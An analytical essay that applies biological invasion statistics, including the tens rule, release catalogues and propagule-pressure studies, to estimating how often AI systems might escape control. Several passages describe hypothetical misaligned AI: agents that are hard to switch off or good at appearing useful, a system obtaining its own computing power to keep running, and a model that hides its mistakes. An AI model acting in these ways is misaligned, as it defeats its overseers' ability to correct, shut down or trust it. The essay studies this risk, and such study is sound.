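# What counts as one introduction when biological invasion rates are applied to AI systems

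## Invasion rates and the four things an AI introduction could be

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species to a place outside its native range. They carry some species on purpose, such as garden plants and game birds, and others by accident, such as small animals in a ship's ballast water. Most introduced species die out in the new place. Some form lasting populations, and a few of these spread and damage native wildlife, crops or waterways. Since the 1980s ecologists have tried to estimate what proportion do.

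Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have compared AI systems to invasive species. They worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers and users do not share, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has been seen yet, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases, and the long record of biological invasions is a tempting substitute.

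Ecologists usually calculate an invasion rate by dividing the number of species that did harm by the number that people introduced. For AI, it is much less clear what to divide by. One could count the models that developers release, the modified versions that other people make from them, the copies running at any time, or the settings in which those copies run. There might be a few dozen released models and many millions of running copies.

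### The stages of an invasion and the tens rule

Ecologists split an invasion into stages. In *introduction*, people move organisms outside their native range. *Establishment* follows if the newcomers form a self-sustaining population. *Spread* is the growth of that population's range, and *impact* is its effect on other species or on people. A species can stop at any stage. For example, a parrot that escapes its cage and dies in the first winter counts only as an introduction.

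The meaning of "invasive" is less settled than the stages are. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, an invasive species is one that spreads beyond its natural range and threatens biodiversity, but some ecologists use the word for any species that spreads, even if it is harmless. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) encountered this ambiguity in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, when they sorted 39 of the field's main hypotheses by theme. They left "invasive" out of their themes and kept establishment and spread separate from impact. The distinction matters to anyone applying an invasion rate to AI systems, because the rate could measure either spread or harm.

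Each stage has a rough counterpart in AI. Introduction is whatever we count as putting an AI system into the world. Establishment would mean that the system keeps itself running without its operators' permission, for instance because it has obtained its own computing power. Spread would mean that it reaches more machines, and impact would be the harm it does on those machines or elsewhere.

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the biological stages is the *tens rule*, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter formulated in 1996. Under the rule, about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and about one established species in ten becomes a pest, so about 1% of introduced species become pests. The fuller version adds an earlier step, in which one imported species in ten escapes into the wild. Counting from all imported species therefore gives 0.1% instead of 1%.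 The rule is also a weak estimate. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, used a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants and found that the share of established species that do harm averages 17% at the scale of countries and 25% at the scale of continents, compared with the rule's 10%.

### Base rates and reference classes

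Someone who applies such a figure to a new case is using it as a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, taken as a first estimate for the next one. Those past cases are the *reference class*. Suppose a port inspector finds an insect she does not recognise and wants to know how likely it is to establish itself. According to the US National Academies, about 10% of insect species introduced into a new range do. If she then learns that the insect came from a biological control programme, in which people release one species to attack another, the figure becomes about 33%. Her estimate for the same insect has tripled because she chose a different reference class.

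The figure also varies with location. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary of the plant study from both authors' climate research centre, gives an average of 11.1% for the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canadian provinces, and as much as 33% for tropical islands. Where a local average is available, it would be a mistake to use the global one instead.

The inspector also needs someone to have recorded the failures. Simberloff and co-authors, who worked with records of birds in Hawaii and Britain, point out that many unsuccessful invasions are never reported in the literature, which makes tests of the tens rule inadequate. Omitting failures shrinks the denominator, so the calculated rate is too high.

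Base rates could still be used for AI, but the estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. An inspector can usually find a class close to her case and then adjust for what she knows about the specimen, but there is no close class for an escaped AI. Plants and animals can live unaided in a suitable climate, whereas today's large models need data centres that somebody owns and pays for. However, a capable AI system might plan around the people trying to remove it, which a weed cannot do. The first difference suggests a lower rate than the ecologists' and the second a higher one, and we cannot tell from the invasion record which matters more.

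### Writers who make the comparison

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest argument for the comparison. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions under which natural selection operates on anything, living or not: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds propagate faster than others. He argues that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) will meet all three. In his account, companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will adopt the agents that perform best, and an agent that is hard to switch off, or good at appearing useful, will tend to stay in use. The resulting agents would be "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning that their behaviour would favour their own propagation at human expense, whether or not they intended it. He concludes that selection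 could produce "AIs that act as an invasive species", and that these could displace humans.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, uses the same image, so the two works are better treated as one argument than as independent sources. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum essay written with extensive help from AI, gives the examples of rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam, and rats on oceanic islands. In each case, a small introduction of a species with a local advantage and fast reproduction led to its dominance over the native species.

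These cases show that a small introduction can have enormous consequences. They do not show how often this happens, because the list includes only invasions that succeeded and leaves out the far more numerous arrivals that died out. Hendrycks's argument is about the direction in which selection pushes, so it does not give a frequency either. A base rate is attractive because it would supply that frequency.

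A more recent dispute concerns how likely and how near the danger is. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable" AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they claim that AI agents may soon give rise to systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution. Press coverage added the comparison with invasive species, which appears in TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but not in the article's quotations from researchers. The philosopher Maarten Boudry then objected. According to *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), he accepts that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat but thinks the three overstate how close it is. They answer with the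 precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective prevention. That argument concerns what to do when the probability is unknown and does not help estimate it.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. It borrows the structure of those models. Applying the tens rule to AI would instead borrow a rate, which raises the question of what to divide by.

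### One model, four units

An invented example helps distinguish the candidates. A developer trains a language model called Quill 2 and puts it on sale. A bank, a hospital group and a small marketing firm start using it.

A *model release* is one trained set of weights made available to users under a name or version number. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. The launch of Quill 2 is one release, whether it attracts ten users or ten million. When the developer trains and launches Quill 3, there are two releases.

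A *fine-tuned variant* is a model that someone makes by training an existing model further. The bank trains Quill 2 on its contracts, the hospital group trains it on medical notes, and a hobbyist who has obtained the weights trains it to stop refusing requests. This produces three variants with weights slightly different from the original's, but there has still been only one release. Hendrycks expects many such variants because individuals, companies and armies want different things from a general-purpose model.

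An *agent instance* is one running copy of a model with its own task, memory and tools. Suppose the bank starts 5,000 copies of its variant one day and gives each a different customer's file. The copies have identical weights but different inputs and tasks. Some finish within minutes and stop running. If the bank does this every working day, it will have run a million instances after 200 working days, all from one variant of one release.

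A *deployment environment* is the setting in which agents run: their tools, permissions, network access, data and monitoring. At the bank, the agents can read files but cannot move money, and staff check their work. At the marketing firm, the agents have open internet access and the company credit card, and nobody reads the logs. Hendrycks imagines a similar contrast in instructions, where one company tells its agents not to break the law and a less scrupulous one tells them not to get caught. A firm can have several environments, but for simplicity each firm here has one.

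Some writers already prefer to look at the setting. In response to the paper by Müller and his co-authors, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment". It would examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model itself, and would help regulators decide when a deployment has become capable enough of evolving to need special controls. An essay on the technology site GeekWire makes a looser complaint, that people discuss AI as if it were a software release when its builders are reshaping environments.

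The four units are related, but nobody can convert a count of one into a count of another without knowing who uses what. Every variant descends from a release, and every instance runs a release or variant inside an environment. But an environment can hold instances of several models, and the same model can run in hundreds of environments.

### What a borrowed 1% does to each count

Take the 1% from the tens rule, purely as an illustration, and let *p* = 0.01 be the chance that one introduction ends in harm. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*, or 0.99. For *N* introductions to pass without a single harmful case, every one of them has to turn out well, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one harmful case is what remains:

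1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that over some period developers make 26 releases, other people turn these into 1,000 variants, and 300 deployment environments run a million instances in total. These counts are invented, though the bank example shows that a million instances is not a large number.

| Unit counted as one introduction | Number (*N*) | Harmful cases expected at 1% each | Chance of at least one |
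|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 26 | 0.26 | about 23% |
| Deployment environment | 300 | 3 | about 95% |
| Fine-tuned variant | 1,000 | 10 | about 99.996% |
| Agent instance | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | practically 100% |

All four rows describe the same period, software and firms. An analyst who counts releases would report that a harmful case is possible but probably won't occur, while one who counts instances would expect ten thousand. Better ecological data would not remove this difference. If one established species in five does harm, as the newer plant data suggest, the overall rate doubles to 2% and the chance of at least one harmful case among the releases rises from 23% to about 41%. Switching from counting releases to counting environments changes the result more than that.

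The calculation assumes that introductions are independent and that a rate measured on species applies unchanged to AI, whatever the unit. Both assumptions need testing. Introductions are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the next, as with coin tosses. Copies of Quill 2 share the same weights and therefore any flaw in them. If all million instances were certain to fail together or not at all, they would count as one introduction, and the chance of harm would drop back to 1%.

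The second assumption is doubtful even for biological invasions. The tens rule gives a rate per species, and one introduced species may involve many separate releases and thousands of animals, so the rule doesn't imply that one rabbit in a hundred starts an invasion. Applying the same 1% to a release and to an instance, as the table does, is the same mistake. "At least one harmful case" is the same event in all four rows and can have only one probability, so at most one row can be right. If the row for releases were right and the instances were independent, the rate per instance would have to be about one in 3.8 million.

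## How ecologists count species, releases and individuals

Ecologists face the same choice of denominator, but they have outcomes to count. Their best records cover organisms that people moved on purpose, especially the insects and fungi that governments import to attack weeds and the birds that settlers carried overseas. Some of these records list each species, each release of it and the number of individuals released, so ecologists can calculate and compare success rates per species, per release and per individual. A release here means letting organisms go in a new place, not launching an AI model.

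### Three success rates from one catalogue

In weed biological control, specialists look for an insect, mite or fungus that feeds on a weed in its native range, and they release it where the weed has become a pest. A world catalogue, now in its fifth edition, covers these deliberate releases in 90 countries up to 2012. The specialists supplied much of the data, including data on failures.

The compilers had to decide when two releases of the same control species were separate events. They counted them separately if any one of these conditions held:

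- the releases took place in different countries;
- they took place in the same country, but the organisms came from different source locations;
- the country and the source were the same, but the target weeds were different;
- they took place in the same country more than five years apart.

If a government releases the same beetle at forty sites over four years, from one source and against one weed, that counts as one release under these rules. Doing the same thing again a decade later counts as a second. The five-year cutoff is a convention, and a ten-year cutoff would have given a smaller total. The rules also exclude unplanned arrivals. About 16% of the biocontrol species later turned up in countries where no one had released them, and the compilers listed those cases in a separate table.

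Counted this way, people had made 1,555 releases of 468 control species against 175 weeds.

| Unit | Number | Established | Clearly damaged the weed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,555 | 982 (63.2%) | 503 of 1,513 (33%) |
| Control species | 468 | 332 (70.9%) | 172 of 449 (38%) |
| Target weed | 175 | does not apply | 115 (65.7%) |

The last column counts damage that reduced the need for other weed control, at least at some sites. Its totals for releases and species are smaller because some organisms had established too recently for anyone to judge their effect.

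All the rates are far above the tens rule. The two establishment rates are also well above the 33% that the National Academies give for biological control insects in general, so even "biological control" is too broad a reference class for some purposes. But the differences within the table matter more here. In the same programmes over the same years, only a third of releases did clear damage, although two-thirds of weeds were clearly damaged. The rate for weeds is higher because a weed counts as controlled if any release against it, anywhere, did enough damage. Likewise, a control species counts as established if any of its releases established. Specialists released 44 different species against the shrub *Lantana camara*, giving it 44 chances to count as controlled, but tried only one species against each of 55 other weeds.

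### Why the gap between species and releases proves little

The first two rows seem to offer a test of whether releases of one species are independent. If they are, a species that people release several times should nearly always establish somewhere. If instead a species always succeeds or always fails, releasing it again does not improve its chance of establishing.

The average control species had 1,555 / 468, or about 3.3, releases. A single release failed with probability 1 − 0.632 = 0.368. If every species had exactly the average number of releases and all releases were independent, the share of species that established at least once would be

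1 − 0.368^3.3 ≈ 0.96

The actual share was 71%. This looks like strong evidence that releases of the same species tend to share a fate.

However, the calculation spreads the releases evenly over the species, which is not how people released them. If people had released 400 of the species once each and the other 68 species 17 times each, there would have been 1,556 releases, almost exactly the real number. If all of those releases were independent, about 253 of the 400 species and practically all of the 68 would establish. That is roughly 321 species, or 68.5% of the 468, slightly below the real figure. The same two percentages are therefore compatible with complete independence, provided that people concentrated their efforts on a few species, because once a species has established somewhere, further successes add to the count of successful releases but not to the count of established species.

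If releases were independent, the share of species that established could be anywhere from about 63% to 96%, depending on how people divided the releases among the species. We can't learn anything about independence from the gap without knowing how many times each species was released.

The same caution applies to moths and butterflies, where the gap is wider. Of 125 species, 65.6% established at least once, but only 51.8% of their 371 releases succeeded. The figures for beetles are much closer, at 70.5% of species and 66.5% of releases. If anything, a wide gap suggests that releases succeed or fail independently, because it means many species failed in one place and succeeded in another. But moths and butterflies fail more often per release, so repeated attempts have more room to help, and specialists may have divided their attempts differently.

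Biological control specialists prefer to reuse a species that has already worked in another country, and many of the releases in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean were of this kind. The number of releases therefore depends partly on earlier success. A statistician who treats it as fixed in advance will overstate how well an untried species would do, because successful species appear in the data more often. AI developers and their customers make a similar choice when they deploy a model widely because it behaved well in a trial.

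### Do bird species always succeed or always fail?

Bird records allow a better test, and ecologists have argued over the answer for decades. In 1991 Daniel Simberloff and William Boecklen proposed that a bird species tends either to succeed everywhere people introduce it or to fail everywhere. On a chain of islands this would produce an "all-or-none" pattern, in which very few species have a mixed record. If they were right, we would learn little more from ten releases of one species than from one, and species would be the natural unit to count.

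Michael Moulton, an ecologist at the University of Florida, has been the main critic. He and a colleague argued in the 1990s that the pattern in perching birds (the order that includes sparrows, finches and thrushes) was mostly an effect of small samples. A species released on only one island cannot have a mixed record. A species released on two islands, with an independent 30% chance of success on each, would have the same outcome on both 58% of the time.

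Moulton, Miller and Tillman (2001), in *Patterns of Success Among Introduced Birds in the Hawaiian Islands*, extended the test to game birds and pigeons and doves. They argued that it should include only species that people had taken to more than one island. A bird that flies over from the next island can look established when new arrivals are only replacing the ones that die. Only pigeons and doves showed any sign of the pattern, and how clear it is even there depends partly on classification. Simberloff and Boecklen had found one mixed species, a sandgrouse, but Moulton and his co-authors used a taxonomy that puts it in a different order.

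People introduced 40 species of game birds to Hawaii, and 12 of them (30%) succeeded on at least one island. Five of the six islands had higher success rates, ranging from 32% to 53%. The likeliest explanation is that the widely distributed species were the ones that did well, so they appear in the figures for several islands, whereas many of the failures appear only once. Averaging the island rates therefore gives a higher figure than counting species, even though the species count treats success on any one island as a success.

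### A test with the releases laid out

*A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) lists every outcome, unlike the weed catalogue, which gives only totals. It covers nineteenth-century introductions of perching birds at nine sites, four in New Zealand, two in Australia and three in the United States. Local societies released 50 species at these sites, in 170 combinations of species and site. Each combination counts as one release, and 69 of them (41%) succeeded.

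Because the list gives the number of sites for each species, the independence test can now use the real distribution. If outcomes were independent, a species released at one site would have a 41% chance of succeeding somewhere, a species released at two sites would have a 65% chance, and one released at all nine would have a 99% chance. Added up over the 50 species, these chances give an expected total of about 35 that succeed at least once, but only 17 did. The calculation already allows for the uneven spread of releases, so the difference shows that outcomes within a species were alike.

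Of the 35 species released at more than one site, 18 failed everywhere, five succeeded everywhere and 12 had mixed records. Most of the differences in outcome were between countries. Within a country, only the rook in New Zealand and the starling in the United States succeeded at one site and failed at another. Some of the agreement within countries may arise because birds can move between neighbouring districts, as Moulton had pointed out for Hawaii.

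Thirteen European species were released in all three countries, so ecologists can compare how the same species fared in different places. The house sparrow succeeded at all eight of its release sites, and the robin failed at all eight of its sites. But the skylark, goldfinch and song thrush each succeeded at all six sites in New Zealand and Australia and failed at all three in the United States. The success rates of the 13 species differed across the three countries by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.03). An ecologist who knew only the species could have predicted the robin's failures but would have been wrong about skylarks in New York, where something about the place or the handling of the birds also mattered.

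This result goes against both simple counting rules. Treating the 170 releases as independent overstates the evidence, while counting 50 species discards the information in the mixed records.

### Using a species' record elsewhere

If introductions of the same species tend to have similar outcomes, a species' history should help predict how later introductions will turn out. Liang, Walther and Shieh (2017), in *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, tested this in Taiwan, where most foreign birds arrive through the pet trade. They found that people had brought 283 species to the main island. Of these, 95 had escaped or been released, and 36 of the 95 had bred in the wild. They counted a species as established after a single record of fledglings leaving the nest, which is a weaker requirement than a self-sustaining population.

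The researchers fed 22 facts about each species into a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits cases into groups with different outcomes. The tree first split the species by how many countries each had already invaded. Of the 39 species that had invaded at least two, 59.0% established in Taiwan, compared with 23.2% of the other 56. Someone judging a newly escaped bird would start from the overall rate of 38% and raise the estimate to 59% on learning that its species had already invaded at least two countries.

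That difference probably overstates how well the method works. The algorithm chose the "two countries" split because it worked well on these same 95 birds, and the researchers had few species to spare, so they set none aside for a separate test. The algorithm then divided the 39 invaders by clutch size into groups of 21 and 18, with establishment rates of 81% and 33%, but groups that small can differ a lot by chance.

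The number of countries a species has invaded also leaves out how many it reached. A popular cage bird that dealers ship to sixty countries may invade two of them even if its chance in each is very low, while a bird that reached only one country can invade at most one, however hardy it is. A success rate for each species would correct this, but calculating it requires data on failed introductions as well.

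*The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) describes the largest collection that includes both. The database has 27,723 records of 971 species, of which 419 (43%) have an established population somewhere. The compilers excluded single escaped birds, such as a macaw that one of them saw flying through an English town, so a lone parrot that escapes and dies in its first winter does not count as an introduction. Excluding such birds raises the success rate.

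A record in the atlas is one species in one place according to one publication. If three books mention the same flock of parakeets, it can have three records, and a spreading population gains more as observers map it. The house sparrow has 1,292 records. Dyer and colleagues warn against calculating the probability of establishment from these counts, because established populations are likely to produce more records than failed ones.

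Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, nevertheless used the records to calculate a success rate for each species. They found that birds that readily try new foods and feeding techniques establish more often. Their main sample has 9,899 successful records and 2,370 failures, a success rate of 81%. The rate at the nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States was half that. The two collections cover different birds and periods, so the rates need not agree, but they differ in the direction that the atlas's compilers would lead us to expect. The comparison between species may still hold if observers over-record successes to a similar degree for all of them, but the rates themselves are not safe to use as base rates.

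### Counting individual animals

Counts of species or releases treat a release of two birds the same as a release of two thousand. Ecologists use the term *propagule pressure* for the number of individuals people release in a place and the number of separate releases. Many regard it as the best single predictor of whether a species will establish.

The simplest formula applies the calculation from the table of AI introductions to animals, treating each one as an independent chance. If *s* is the probability that one individual founds a lasting population and *n* is the number released, the probability of establishment is

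1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If *s* is 5%, two animals have about a 10% chance of establishing a population, ten have about 40%, and a hundred have more than 99%. Each additional animal adds less than the one before because the population is more likely to have established already. A single deer cannot breed alone, so for animals that need a mate, *s* is just a way to account for each animal's contribution to the group's chance.

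Hoofed mammals introduced to New Zealand provide evidence that a species is more likely to establish when more animals are released. Forsyth and Duncan (2001), in *Propagule Size and the Relative Success of Exotic Ungulate and Bird Introductions*, studied 14 species that people introduced between about 1851 and 1926. The 11 species that established had been introduced in larger numbers than the three that failed. But the successful species also had shorter maximum lifespans, so something other than numbers might explain why they established.

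The researchers therefore compared introductions within each deer species. This removes most of the differences in biology, so it gives stronger evidence than comparing species that happen to have arrived in different numbers. Six species had both successes and failures. In five of them, every successful group was larger than every unsuccessful one. In the sixth, red deer, groups of three had both succeeded and failed. Across all the species, all ten introductions of six or more animals succeeded, while 13 of the 16 smaller ones failed.

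Forsyth and Duncan merged releases at the same place that followed each other closely. For example, they counted groups of five, eight and four Himalayan tahr, a kind of wild goat, as a single introduction of 17 animals, although people had released them in 1904, 1909 and 1919. The weed catalogue's rules would have made the last group a separate release. Merging makes sense if the later animals joined a surviving herd, because counting the releases separately would record one herd as three successes.

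The results do not fit the simple formula very well. If the smaller groups averaged three animals, their success rate of 3 in 16 implies that *s* was about 7%. A group of six would then have a one-in-three chance of success and a group of 18 about a 71% chance, so it would be very unlikely for all ten larger groups to succeed, as they did. The data look more like a threshold, which could reflect an Allee effect, where a population that is too small does worse because its members depend on one another's help. However, 26 introductions are too few to locate such a threshold precisely, and two sambar deer populations grew from a single pair.

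*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis by Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), also supports a link between the number of individuals and the chance of establishment. According to *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, a modelling study of plant communities, the meta-analysis found an S-shaped relationship, in which the chance of establishment rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. This shape is consistent with an Allee effect but doesn't prove one, because the simple formula also produces an S when the number of individuals is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

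### The dissent over birds

Moulton and his collaborators have long doubted that propagule pressure is as important as is often claimed. Moulton, Sanderson and Labisky (2001) found weak evidence for its effect among game birds in Hawaii and New Zealand. In the other Hawaiian study that year, Moulton and colleagues found that game birds that succeeded on the island of Hawaii had generally arrived in larger numbers than those that failed. There were exceptions, including a single pair of peafowl that founded a population and 546 Gambel's quail that did not.

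The most direct challenge is *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (Moulton and Cropper, 2019), which reanalyses a published database of 832 releases. Moulton and Cropper found no tendency for larger groups to do better among releases of two to ten birds, where numbers should matter most if they matter at all. Releases of 11 to 100 birds did not do significantly better than releases of two to ten. They then divided all 832 releases into 38 size classes and again found no significant relationship between release size and success.

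Regrouping the counts they published into broader bands gives a more mixed picture.

| Birds released | Number of releases | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 34% |
| 101 to about 1,000 | 202 | 51% |
| More than about 1,000 | 95 | 40% |

There is a modest rise, which reverses in the largest size classes. The test on size classes could easily miss it because it reduces 832 releases to 38 points. When Moulton and Cropper ran an ordinary regression on the individual releases, they found a significant positive effect. They reject that result because it pools very different species and places, and because five species of game bird account for 280 of the 832 releases. They also object that the recorded totals are often misleading. Managers keep releasing pheasants for hunters long after the birds have established, so a large total may result from success.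 One pheasant entry in the database totals more than four million birds.

These are fair objections to calling propagule pressure the dominant cause, but they do not show that it has no effect, and the within-species evidence from deer is hard to explain without one. The bird data do rule out the simple formula with the same *s* for every bird. If groups of about six succeed 28% of the time, *s* must be about 5%. A group of 11 would then have a 45% chance of success and a group of 50 more than 90%, but only 34% of groups of 11 to 100 birds succeeded.

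The obvious explanation is that birds in one release are not independent, since they face the same climate and predators and have often suffered the same journey. In their study of the nine sites, Moulton and Cropper noted that of 150 larks shipped together to Australia in 1860, seven survived. If the survivors arrived too weak to breed, loading another 150 onto the same ship would have helped much less than the formula implies. Each individual's chance also depends on the kind of animal. Forsyth and Duncan found that hoofed mammals did far better than birds at the same group size. Multiplying a per-instance rate by a million copies of an AI model relies on the same assumption of independence that failed for the birds.

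### Statistical models for related species and shared sites

Ecologists no longer have to choose between treating every release as independent and collapsing each species into one result. A *mixed model* estimates how much introductions resemble each other and adjusts the conclusions accordingly. For a release with probability *p* of success, one version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *x* + *u* + *v*

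The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. The variable *x* is something measurable, such as the logarithm of the number of birds, and *b* is its effect. The other two terms are adjustments, with *u* shared by all releases of the same species and *v* by all releases at the same site. Robins would have a strongly negative *u*, and the three American sites would have a negative *v*.

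The model is "mixed" because it estimates *a* and *b* as fixed numbers but treats the adjustments as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and estimates how wide those curves are. If the curve for species is very narrow, releases of one species are no more alike than releases of different species, and each release counts almost fully as new evidence. If the curve is wide, the hundredth pheasant release adds little to what we learned from the first ninety-nine about birds in general.

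The width matters because applying even a correct average rate to every species overestimates how many will establish after several releases. Suppose half of all species have a 75% chance of establishing at each release and the other half have a 5% chance. The average is 40%, close to the rate at the nine sites. If every species had a 40% chance, 87% would establish at least once in four releases. With the two different rates, 99.6% of the first half and about 19% of the second would establish, which makes 59% overall.

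The model also improves the estimates for individual species. A species that failed in its only release might have been unlucky, so the model moves that species' estimate towards the average. The robin failed in all eight of its releases, which justifies a much lower estimate.

Different species can also be alike because they are related. In the weed catalogue, all 25 of the cactus species that specialists targeted came under some degree of control, compared with 27 of the 44 in the daisy family. Treating the cacti as 25 independent successes would overstate the evidence, since they share a body plan and often the same insect enemies. A mixed model can allow for this by correlating the species adjustments, so that closer relatives on the evolutionary tree have more similar ones. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly the outcomes follow the tree, from 0, where relatedness makes no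 difference, to 1, where species are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches. Wang and Liu estimated λ at 0.61 for establishment success in birds, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.76, so closely related birds tend to have similar chances of establishing. After allowing for relatedness, they still found that propagule pressure had the largest effect of the variables they tested.

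Analyses also need to account for differences among sites, because people tended to send different birds to different places. Introductions had seemed to fail more often in the tropics and on mainlands, and many ecologists thought the numerous native species there kept newcomers out. Blackburn and Duncan (2001), in *Determinants of establishment success in introduced birds*, used a model that accounts for differences among both species and regions. Once the model allowed for which species people had taken where, the pattern no longer supported that explanation.

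These methods cannot correct for failures missing from the record. They also need data on the same species in several places and on several species in the same place to separate *u* from *v*. In the database of 832 bird releases, 89 of the 202 species have only one release. If that release failed, the cause could have been the species, the place or bad luck, and we cannot tell which from that species' record alone. We would have the same problem with an AI model that only one company had ever deployed.

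## The case for counting model releases

Of the four units, the release is most like a species. Members of a species share inherited traits, which helps explain why the robin failed at every site. Copies of a released model such as Quill 2 have even more in common than robins, which differ genetically, because the copies' identical weights give them the same abilities and the same tendencies on a given input.

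Suppose that Quill 2 tends to hide its mistakes. Training produced that tendency once, before the marketing firm became a customer, and every copy the firm starts inherits it. Counting each copy as an introduction therefore counts the same fault thousands of times.

Carmakers reason in a similar way about recalls. If engineers find a faulty brake design, the company recalls every car with that design without waiting to see which ones crash. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) includes US recall rates among many possible base rates for the harm an AI might do. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within 50 years of production, but only 25% of the cars on the road and about 2.2% of the components in use were under a recall notice. The paper also estimates an owner's chance of dying from a defective component at about one in 27 million, assuming that a dangerous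 defect kills one owner in a million.

The rate of serious faults per car model measures how often designers let one through, while the rate per owner measures a driver's risk. People who worry about misaligned AI mostly want the rate per model, because the fault they fear arises in training and is then present in every copy.

### Testing and regulation by model

Developers already test and document AI by model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report called a system card with each release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases the risk assessment on the capabilities of the individual model. The company also compared the new model with its predecessors, and an automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Claude Mythos 5. Models from one company can therefore differ measurably in a trait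 relevant to risk, much as related species do. An analyst can look up test results for each release, but nobody has comparable results for each of a million instances.

However, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, and evidence about one model can change its view of another. In the September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in an August risk report, before the new model's launch.

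Much regulation also applies to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) clarified which models and companies have duties under the EU's AI Act. A model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain other outputs, such as images. The Commission says providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include losing control of the model. These extra duties begin at 10^25 operations, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches that threshold or they expect it to.

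This gives model releases a practical advantage as a unit, because the company responsible for each model is known and someone keeps a list. But lawmakers need a unit with a responsible company attached, and a unit can meet that need without being a good denominator for an invasion rate. The AI Act, for example, would work the same way even if copies of a model behaved independently.

### Freitas-Groff's estimate for one new species

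Freitas-Groff used the species comparison to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. He treated the arrival of such an AI as that of one newly intelligent species and asked what share of other species had died out after similar arrivals. Humans are the obvious precedent. About 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out in the millennia after people reached them.

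If humans are the only precedent, the estimate is 50%. However, Freitas-Groff thought that other great apes might also count as intelligent newcomers. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knew the other seven had not caused any extinctions. The average over all eight is

(50% + 7 × 0%) / 8 = 6.25%

He then did the same for all primates. Dividing 50% by the 450 species he counted gives about 0.11%. He repeated the calculation for genera (groups of closely related species) and for the mammal species he projected would die out within a century.

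| Measure of loss | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% (8 species) | 0.11% (450 species) |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% (4 genera) | 0.93% (72 genera) |
| Mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% (8 species) | 0.04% (450 species) |

The animals that died out are the same across each row, so the estimate for megafauna species falls by a factor of 450 only because Freitas-Groff counts more species as comparable arrivals. He chose apes and primates because many have large frontal lobes and some use tools, and he left out extinct species to avoid counting very short-lived ones. Including extinct apes would have lowered the estimate further.

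The 6.25% is the product of a one-in-eight chance that the AI is like humans and a 50% chance that a given species dies out if it is. Dividing by eight makes sense for someone who has no idea whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or an orangutan. But such an AI is by definition better than humans at the things that set humans apart from orangutans, so most people who accept the comparison should put the chance well above one in eight. An opponent could reply that humans are a single case, chosen because of the damage they did.

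Freitas-Groff averaged the figures across all the rows and columns, giving some more weight than others. For the first fifty years after the arrival of superhuman AI, his summary gives an ordinary weighted mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.52%. The geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root, which reduces the influence of large values. These two averages also differ by more than a factor of ten.

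The megafauna losses took place over some 36,000 years, as people reached different parts of the world. An ecologist following the weed catalogue's rules would count these arrivals as separate introductions of one species. Freitas-Groff counts them as one arrival. That suits the question of what humans did to the world's large animals, but his "one species" already includes many releases in many places.

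### What the mammal figures measure

Freitas-Groff also used data on invasive mammals, which are closer to the invasion rates discussed so far. From a study of birds on islands, he estimated that each introduced predatory mammal raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, and that introduced herbivores did not raise it.

These figures measure the harm predators do to other species once they have established themselves. He assumed that the mammals had been on the islands for 200 years, so the estimate excludes populations that died out soon after landing. To get a rate per introduced species, one would have to multiply by the chance that an introduced predator establishes itself.

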